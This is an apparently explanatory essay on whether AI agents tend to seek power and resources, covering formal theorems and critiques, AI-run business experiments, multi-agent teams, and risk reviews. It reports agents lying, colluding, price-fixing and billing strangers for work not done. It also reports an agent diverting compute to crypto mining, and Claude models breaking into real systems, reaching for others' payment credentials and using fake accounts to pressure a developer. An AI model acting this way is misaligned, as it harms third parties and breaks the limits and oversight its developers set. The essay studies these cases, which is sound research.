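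Other critics said that trade and cooperation are also useful for almost any goal. The model partly supports this, because its agent trades for as long as trading brings in more than taking. How strong the agent is compared with everyone else determines how long that lasts. Whether the agent trades or takes hardly matters for the 2016 claim, because a machine that paid for everything would still be gathering resources.

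Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. In their model, extra resources can never harm the agent, though in reality owning more can attract theft, taxes and suspicion. The agent also never miscalculates, and it exists outside the universe it acts on. They say the model can't show when an agent with limited powers of reasoning would start to seek resources.

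### Counting goals behind two doors

The region model shows what an agent would do given its values. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what would be best under *most* possible values.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, where door A leads to one outcome and door B leads to a choice of three. If the utilities of the four outcomes are drawn at random from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind door B three times in four. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal should therefore predict that it will choose B.

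The argument does not need random utilities. An agent that values the outcome behind A at 10 and the three outcomes behind B at 1, 2 and 3 chooses A. Those four values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The 10 is behind A in six of them and behind B in the other 18, so the agent would choose B in most cases. The same count holds for any four different values, so for every goal that favours A, most rearrangements of its values favour B.

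Turner and colleagues generalise this. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, then at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. They also define a position's power as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many goals. If utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power behind door A is 1/2 and the power behind door B is 3/4.

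Shutdown is like door A because it usually leads to a single state with nothing after it. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up at "game over", while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. Staying alive is therefore best under most ways of scoring the game, including ways that no designer would choose.

The theorems hold under fairly strict conditions:

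- The world has a finite number of states and actions, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- The agent acts perfectly. Turner and colleagues note that even superhuman systems rarely do this in complicated environments.
- The agent's goal is a score for each state of the world, added up or averaged over time.
- The larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, apart from the labels. Irregular random events can spoil the match.
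- For the general result about shutdown, the agent cares only about its average score in the very long run, so a delay costs it nothing.

None of these theorems is about money, energy or materials. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power. They also give an example in which moving to the more powerful position is best for only a third of random goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

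They also observe that power depends on what an agent knows how to do. Everyone who buys a lottery ticket could in principle choose the winning one, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. A weak agent may likewise do better with a few options it understands than with a huge number it doesn't know how to use. A more capable agent can use more of them, so a superintelligence could have good reasons to seek positions, and perhaps resources, that would be worthless to a less able system.

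### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to Bostrom's inference that agents are likely to pursue something because it would be useful for many goals. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and would probably fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on its usefulness, the time and effort required, the risks and the alternatives. A superintelligence that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because hoarding would delay the milk.

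The doors can show how much this matters. Suppose an agent's best outcome behind A is worth 0.6 and its best outcome behind B is worth 0.9, but door B is hard to open and an agent that fails ends up with nothing. If *p* is the chance of failure, B is the better choice only when

0.9 × (1 − *p*) > 0.6,

which means that *p* must be below one third. The agent would certainly like to be on the other side of door B. It may still be rational for it to walk through A.

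People have replied to Gallow that a superintelligence would face few drawbacks in acquiring resources. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so people who say this are assuming something about what the agent wants. That answer is fair for drawbacks such as lost time or harm to other people, but less so for the chance of failure, which greater skill would reduce whatever the agent wanted.

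Gallow then asks what would follow if a superintelligence's desires were random. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second, so neither choice is certain, but the agent can still be biased towards one. Gallow calls an act convergent in a weak sense if an agent with *n* options is more than 1/*n* likely to choose it. Gallow finds three such biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

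The bias towards more choices later matters because in some decisions an agent keeps its choices open by getting resources. Gallow accepts that the two can overlap but denies that they are the same. More options take longer to consider, and having more than others can cause resentment. The remaining disagreement is about how often real decisions resemble the choice between the two doors. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to every decision an agent might face, and for an arbitrary agent in an arbitrary universe there may not be one. But a machine in a human economy would be in a more familiar situation. People use money because they can exchange it for many other things, so an agent with money usually has more choices later.

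Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse, each stronger than the last: that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things, and that agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, an agent with several goals won't necessarily sacrifice the rest for one of them.

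This is a strong reply to the argument for catastrophe, which depends on the boldest claim, but the 2016 claim about resources depends only on the second. Thorstad remarks that he hopes to be paid every month, and a superintelligence with similar scruples might also earn, save and invest a great deal. If it were as good at earning money as Bostrom and Carlsmith expect, it could own an enormous amount without robbing anyone.

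*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a different worry, that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one familiar account, a means promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Another account is based on how well the means fits the goal. The paper argues that neither supports the dangerous version of the thesis.

### Whether counting goals predicts anything

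Thorstad also objects to the counting method behind Turner and colleagues' theorems. Suppose engineers replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by staying active. The same counting argument would then imply that most goals favour Dreamland, and that engineers could make any dangerous agent safe by telling it about Dreamland.

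It seems much more likely that a sensible agent would regard all those states as more or less the same. If so, the number of states behind a door is a poor guide to what an agent will choose, because that number depends on how the modeller divides up the world. A defender could say that money and energy lead to outcomes that really differ, such as a cured disease or a finished bridge. That is plausible, but it relies on some idea of which differences the agent cares about, and the theorem was supposed not to need one.

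Thorstad also denies that an agent might easily have had a rearranged version of its goal. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those values swapped is possible, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad was lucky not to become that person. Training doesn't shuffle values at random either. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

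To show that modern systems understand what people want, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Such an answer is rather weak evidence of what a model would do during a long task with access to money and computers. MIRI would add that understanding human values is different from having them.

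An experiment that Thorstad discusses suggests another way an agent could come to seek resources. Researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in a place with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The keys had been useful only for opening chests, but the agent had learned to treat them as something like a final goal. An agent could therefore come to hoard resources because its training had often rewarded getting them, without working out that they would be useful. Thorstad doubts that a language model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would make such a crude mistake, and current models can explain why collecting keys for their own sake is a mistake.

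### When power is a poor guide

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to keep what is right in the thesis while assuming as little as possible about the agent's goals. He imagines a "random agent" about which we know only that it maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to everything. He then compares positions by the lotteries they offer, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each.

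If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. Free information has this effect because an agent can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, a result associated with I. J. Good. Tarsney also describes a stronger advantage, in which a position extends the available lotteries in every direction, so that the agent could do a little better whatever it wanted. A random agent is then practically certain to choose that position. More money, energy or computing power might have this effect, and this is probably the best mathematical support for the claim that agents would seek resources. But Tarsney warns that a resource that helps with any goal at all is a considerable idealisation. Most real choices also rule something out, even if it is only another use of the same time.

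He then proves that no complete ranking by power can always predict what a random agent will choose. His example works for three or more outcomes. With four, an agent in one position can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

| Agent's preferences | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can favour one outcome |
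|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid disaster, so it prefers a position that lets it rule out a bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers one that gives it the best chance of the one outcome it likes. Neither position is simply more powerful, and predicting which one an agent would choose requires knowing something about its preferences.

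The difficulty largely disappears if an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. For nearly any goal, having that power is better than nearly any alternative. It can still be rational not to try for it, because the attempt might fail. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent would get a value of 0.95 from near-absolute power and nothing from a failed attempt. If it can expect only 0.1 by leaving things as they are, the attempt is worth making even with an 89% chance of failure. If it can already expect 0.9, it should try only when the chance of failure is below about 5%.

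So the thesis is most useful for predicting the behavior of a system like the one in Bostrom's takeover scenario, which has no equals and might succeed. Tarsney thinks it may be relatively uninformative about agents in a crowded world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power, and trying for it is dangerous and can mean giving up a quiet life. Such agents could still have ordinary reasons to earn money, as most people do, but predicting how much they would want requires some knowledge of their goals.

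An agent can gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. In his example, friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and refuse to give way. Tarsney leaves for later work the question of when disempowering others would itself be a convergent goal. He also allows that an agent might dislike seeking power, and so could refuse to seek it even when power would help it.

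### Goals that nobody can identify

Bostrom gives three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers knew how to give it a goal, people could ask them what the goal was. If engineers had copied it from a human brain, it might have kept that person's motives. If neither applied, people could still work out what would be useful for nearly any goal. This third way is the instrumental convergence thesis, which doesn't require knowing the superintelligence's goal.

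People might be able to predict that a superintelligence would seek resources even if they could not understand its goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligence that might want something "too cognitively alien to be described in English". People could still expect it to want electricity if its goal required a working computer.

But the predictions become less reliable the stranger the goal is. The theorems treat an unknown goal as equally likely to be any version of itself with the same values assigned to different outcomes, but a goal isn't random just because people don't know it. The training that produced it may have favoured or discouraged acquiring resources. Observers would also not know how easily the agent could be satisfied, or which outcomes it would treat as different. An agent with concepts that humans lack might see no difference between a forest and a car park, or see large differences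 between two grains of sand.

It would be especially hard to predict when such a system would stop acquiring resources. In the region model, the agent leaves a place alone if it values the place more than the resources it could take from it, and nobody could estimate that value without understanding the goal. People also couldn't easily infer the goal from the system's purchases, because the thesis predicts that systems with very different goals would buy much the same things, such as land, chips and electricity.

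## What AI agents have done with money, computers and organisations

The theorems on instrumental convergence describe perfectly rational agents, which nobody has built. But companies have given real AI agents bank accounts, shops and employees, and a few agents have taken resources they weren't given.

Most of these agents were told to make money, so their results are evidence of how well they can gain resources, but little evidence of whether they would seek resources without instructions. Cases in which an agent took something unasked are better evidence of motive, though they can have several causes. The agent may have wanted money or computers for an assigned task, or training may have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. The agent may also have a lasting wish for resources, in which case it would presumably pursue them during unrelated tasks and try to keep them when a task was over.

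### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2* comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. In it, a model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. If it goes more than ten days without paying, the run ends early. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and collects the cash. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or try to substitute worse goods, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

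The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month. The leading models kept working at a steady rate all year and were good at getting low prices by haggling or finding another supplier.

Astra ended with $15,515, 31 times the money it started with, but it couldn't multiply its money that much again, because one machine can sell only so many drinks and snacks and the model has no way to open a second. The test therefore measures whether an agent can run a small business for a long time without losing track of what it is doing, which earlier models often failed to do. It doesn't measure whether a system can grow by reinvesting its income in more copies of itself.

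The agent's instructions make maximising profit its primary goal and state that Andon Labs will judge it solely on its bank balance, so its pursuit of money is not evidence of a wish of its own. Its methods are more revealing. LampLighter (2026), in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*, relayed a TechCrunch report that Claude Opus 5 had lied and colluded in the simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic mentions that Claude Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices in a business test, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical. Nobody told these models to cheat, but they treated a target that counted only money as more important than rules they could state.

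### Real shops and new businesses

Agents have done worse with real customers. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold goods for less than it had paid and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a later AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away all its stock.

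The store in that headline is a larger experiment. An agent called Luna received $100,000, which it used to sign a lease, negotiate with suppliers and hire human employees, according to *World's first AI store manager*, an episode page from the broadcaster Kim Komando. By mid-September the store had no customers and was losing money fast. At a café in Stockholm, Andon Labs signed the lease and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described the café's first two weeks as a success.

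Luna and Mona had quite a variety of resources, including premises, money, stock and staff, because Andon Labs was willing to provide them. This fits Carlsmith's suggestion that people may hand resources to AI systems in return for their help. It is much weaker evidence that an agent could acquire such resources by its own efforts.

The most recent test required agents to come up with a business as well as run it. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, a browser and email. The agents could create more agents to help them, but they could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers. They had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something people couldn't get by asking a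 chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours without human help.

| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

All fifteen businesses lost money. Astra had the smallest average loss because it spent little. Fable lost more than twice as much as Astra but was the only model to find more than one customer. Three days is a very short time to judge a new company, and many human founders would also have lost a few hundred dollars by then. But the results do show that the best models of late 2026 couldn't quickly turn $1,000 into more, even with every account and tool they were likely to need.

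Agents given looser rules behaved worse and earned no more. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. After email providers blocked its messages, Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them so many messages that one complained in public. In an earlier trial, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave an agent 24 hours to expand an existing phone app. It gained five users, brought in no new revenue and lost $447.

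The seven agents spent about $360 on purchases, and the computing needed to run them cost about $2,800, or roughly $400 per agent. They had no income, so none of them could have paid for more copies of itself.

Almost every agent also chose to spend most of the 72 hours asleep, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours without a break. One would hardly expect this from a system with a strong drive to acquire things, especially one told to make as much money as it could, although waiting can be sensible when computing is expensive.

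### Loans and elections that nobody prescribed

When agents are told to make a profit, their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done without that instruction. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) left the instruction out and looked for economic behaviour among agents that had no assigned roles as buyers or sellers and no strategy to follow.

One study simulated small worlds, each with six identical agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 units a day plus 0.08 units for each model call, and was permanently out when its energy reached zero. Three cybersecurity puzzles were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only a correct solution created new energy. The agents could send messages, give energy to one another, vote and stand for office. Each of the 24 main worlds ran for up to 25 days.

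Zhang and Shang first ran one world without puzzles. Its agents sent 83 messages and chose leaders, who selected public supplies of energy, but no agent gave energy to another. In the first 12 main worlds, where puzzles were available, agents made 86 energy transfers, although two of those worlds had none. In 34 of the transfers, the recipient didn't have enough energy for the next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients were still active after it. Agents also made loans and promised work in exchange for votes.

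In half of these 12 worlds, the winner of the election decided who got the puzzles. In the other half, the winner had only a title, and the computer assigned the puzzles at random. Inequality, measured on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines access to work with energy held, was 0.085 higher where the winner had real authority. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 40. Winners with authority gave themselves more of the work, but they also left fewer days with no work assigned. One candidate promised another agent a puzzle in return for its support, won, gave all three puzzles to others, and later admitted breaking the promise.

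The agents' standard instructions included a sentence telling them to survive. When Zhang and Shang removed it in four worlds, little changed. In four other worlds, they still displayed the energy balances, but the balances had no effect, so no agent could drop out. There was 1 transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in the matching worlds, while promises of work and contested elections were more common.

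This looks like instrumental behaviour, since the agents mostly stopped transferring energy when it no longer did anything. But the drop in transfers came almost entirely from two GPT worlds, and the whole increase in promises of work came from two DeepSeek worlds. With only two worlds for each kind of model, it is hard to know whether this is a general pattern or a difference between the two companies' models.

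The phrase "without being told to" also needs qualifying. Nobody told the agents to trade, but the experimenters gave them tools for transferring energy and for voting, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about loans and elections. The agents also weren't especially good at supporting themselves. In the 12 main comparison worlds, they solved 62 of up to 900 available puzzles, which produced 944 units of energy, while the daily charges alone came to nearly 2,400. They lived mainly on the energy they had started with. A good part of their economic activity consisted of giving energy to other agents that were about to run out, which is, if anything, evidence against the idea that they wanted to hoard it.

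### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

In the Zhang and Shang experiment, the agents used only what the experimenters had provided. An AI agent called ROME, however, diverted some of its developers' computing power to mining cryptocurrency during its training, which none of its tasks called for. Mining means doing calculations that a digital currency rewards with new coins. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME to do programming and other computer work, and describes it in *Let It Flow* (2025). The team found out about the mining through security alerts about its servers' network traffic, and matched the alerts to times when the agent was running code.

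The team trained ROME by reinforcement learning in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain mistakes and limit network access. Each attempt at a task involved many actions but received only one score. The team's training algorithm divides the credit for that score among stretches of interaction with the environment, rather than among single words as older methods do.

This process could have produced the mining by accident. If the agent happened to start mining during an attempt that also solved the task, training could have reinforced the mining along with the steps that led to the solution. A few such coincidences might make mining more frequent even though it contributed nothing. The agent may instead have been imitating its training data. People have written many programs and guides for mining, and a model with access to powerful chips might reproduce one.

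The third possibility, which Omohundro's argument would suggest, is that the agent worked out that money would be useful and tried to get some. This seems the least likely, because coins would not have helped with a programming exercise in a sandbox and ROME was not an especially capable planner. It solved 57.4% of the problems on a well-known test of software repair and 24.7% on a harder test of command-line work.

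The team regarded the behaviour as a side effect of training an agent to use tools. That is probably right, but "side effect" covers both accidental reward and imitation, and it doesn't strictly exclude planning. To distinguish these explanations, it would help to know what the agent wrote just before it began mining, whether mining became more common during training, whether the agent ever tried to keep or spend the coins, and whether the finished model mines when given an unrelated task on a different machine. None of this is public. The episode shows that training can produce an agent that takes computing power nobody offered it, but it doesn't show that the agent wanted the money.

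### Intrusions during security tests

Much more is known about four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. All four happened during tests of hacking ability. The model's task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic includes in its released products. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each.

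| Model | What happened | How it treated the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation despite strong signs that they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
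| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided it was on a copy of the internet, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it couldn't abandon its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic's view of the incidents became harsher over time. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed the first three on 30 July and treated them as closer to operational failures. Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but it later retreated from that position. In September it said its July assessment had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive,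 Dario Amodei, accepted criticism of how the company had handled the matter.

The September assessment identified two faults, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning" (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and "recklessness" (continuing to try to solve the task even when this could do harm). Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record after changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model could evidently recognise one too, but was worse at it when doing so would have interfered with its task.

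Mythos 5 also tried to get money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service and continued the task. This is about as close as the record comes to Omohundro's chess robot, because nothing in its instructions was about money and it looked for some because that would have helped with the task. But it needed only a small amount for a specific purpose, and a free service worked just as well. An agent with a lasting goal of acquiring resources would have had reasons to keep looking.

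Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempts to escape oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop. This supports the first explanation, that the models pursued an assigned task recklessly. But the task was to break into a computer, and hacking a real company instead of a fictional one departs much less from that task than theft would from playing chess. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

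Another reason for caution is that the judgement comes from the company that made the models, although METR has agreed to investigate independently. The judgement also depends partly on the models' written reasoning, which can leave out things that affect their decisions. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other incident as serious. But the first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that gathered more than it needed inside a closed test environment.

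In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Mythos 5 a similar challenge and deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one of them it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). People's cooperation is also a resource, and the model tried to get it by deception, again to complete a task it had been given.

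Newer models did better in Anthropic's simulated version of its own incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that improved training is responsible. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise a test. If they recognise tests, the lower figure is weaker evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

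### Why METR rated the risk as low

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment in its models was unlikely to cause one, because the models probably have no great hidden abilities, severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if it went unnoticed. But the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

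Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

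The failed businesses are consistent with METR's explanation, since an agent that can't make a profit in three days with a bank account and a debit card could not accumulate a fortune. But METR's reason for reassurance weakens as models improve, and it would not apply to a superintelligence. The models' abilities are also uneven. The same generation of models that could hardly sell anything could get into a security company's database, so failure at honest trade may be a poor guide to what an agent could obtain in other ways.

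A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

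## Whether one aim could be pursued in many domains at once

A system that is good at law, chemistry and trade may still work on only one of them at a time. Running several copies would let it work on all three at once, but the copies might not be working together. AI companies already run huge numbers of copies of the same model, mostly on unrelated jobs for different customers. Alfonseca and colleagues' claim requires copies that serve one aim, which means that the legal work has to fit the chemistry and somebody has to notice when it doesn't.

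### What copying offers

The owner of a trained model can copy it onto as many computers as are available, and every copy starts with the same skills and knowledge, whereas a company that needs a thousand more engineers has to find, hire and train them. The copies can work day and night, and the owner can improve them all at once. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a mathematics project in which staff moved the agents to a better version of the model partway through.

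Copies of the same AI also have the same weaknesses. If one copy misreads a contract, another copy checking its work may make the same mistake.

Copies of the same model also don't behave identically once they start work. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, set two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against each other in nine programming contests, which rarely ended in a tie. A copy that happened to start with a problem it could solve went on to try harder ones, while one that started with an impossible problem often used up much of its budget and then became too cautious.

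Copies with the same goal may be rivals. Two copies that each want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible have good reason to cooperate, because every paperclip counts for both of them. But if each copy wants to own as much money as possible itself, the two compete for the same money. Whether copying a system multiplies its effort towards one aim therefore depends partly on the aim.

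### Amdahl's law

Most large jobs include some work that nobody can divide. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out how much this limits the benefit of adding processors, and the same reasoning applies to workers. If *p* is the share of a job that can be split up and *n* is the number of workers, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

Suppose 95% of a job can be split up. Ten workers finish it about 7 times as fast as one worker, and a hundred finish it about 17 times as fast. Ten thousand workers are only about 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% still takes the same amount of time. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the workers spend no time explaining things to one another.

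The limit is tighter when a project has to wait for the physical world. One agent working alone might need 60 months to design a new battery, plan a factory and do the paperwork. Laboratory tests would add 12 months, official approval of the site 10 months and construction 18 months, for a total of 100 months. Ten thousand agents who divided the first 60 months of work perfectly would finish it in under five hours, but the project would still take 40 months, so it would be only 2.5 times as fast.

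Better planning could shorten the project to 30 months if the officials considered the site while the laboratory tests were running. MIRI expects a superintelligence to save a good deal of time this way. But the officials would have to agree to start early, and more copies of the agent wouldn't speed up their review.

Amdahl's law limits how fast a team can finish one job much more than how many jobs it can do at once. The same 10,000 agents could start a battery factory, a shipping line and a law firm in the same week. If the projects didn't depend on one another, all three would be ready in the time the slowest one took. Waiting would therefore slow each of a superintelligence's projects, but it wouldn't limit how many domains the superintelligence could work in.

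### Two large agent teams

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a group of about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid that starts at rest and is then pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. The proof took them 88 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write and verify a computer-checkable version.

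People did some of the coordinating. Staff chose the problem, asked some groups of agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well, and asked others to prove the opposite. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Staff later used Codex, one of OpenAI's AI tools, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them. The group that found the proof had received these ideas.

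While working on the problem, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That is about one message per 48,000 tokens, which suggests that the agents worked mostly alone. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars. OpenAI didn't describe a comparison run with fewer agents, so it is hard to tell how much of the success came from the number of agents and how much from a better model.

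Credit for the proof is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's models for closely related work, and according to Quanta Magazine he appears to suggest that the company's researchers or agents may have benefited from that work. OpenAI denies that they saw it, but can't rule out that anonymised data from his use of its products helped improve its models.

The same month, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The agents had "only high-level direction" from Anthropic's scientists. They examined more than 200,000 sequences, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026).

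Claude agents searching for new enzyme systems identified 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20 for further study, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). A search like this is easy to divide because each agent can examine its own share of the sequences without waiting for the others. After the search, researchers had to run laboratory tests, which more copies of Claude couldn't speed up. The enzyme system's function was still unknown when Anthropic announced the discovery.

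Each of the two teams worked for a few days in one field, on a problem that people had chosen. The agents didn't have to buy anything, win anyone's consent or deal with opponents, and a bad idea wasted only computing time. An aim that covers several domains requires compromises between them. If the chemists need another six months, someone has to decide whether to borrow more money, renegotiate a contract or give up on the chemistry. The agents can't use a proof checker to find out whether they chose well. The two projects show that thousands of copies can work on one problem, but they didn't test this kind of decision.

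### When more agents help and when they get in the way

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Agents in some teams worked separately, while those in others talked to one another, reported to a coordinator, or did both. Each team had about the same total computing budget as the single agent.

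| Type of task | Change in success compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% better |
| Finding information on the web | 35% worse to 9% better |
| Office tasks | 11% worse to 6% better |
| Command-line work | 19% worse to 2% better |
| Software repair | 2% to 15% worse |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% worse |

Financial analysis suited teams because several agents could look into different sources at once. With a coordinator, the average score rose from 35% to 63%. The steps of a Minecraft task have to be done in order, since each one changes what is possible next. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and made it. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. The average score fell from 57%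 for a single agent to between 17% and 35% for the teams.

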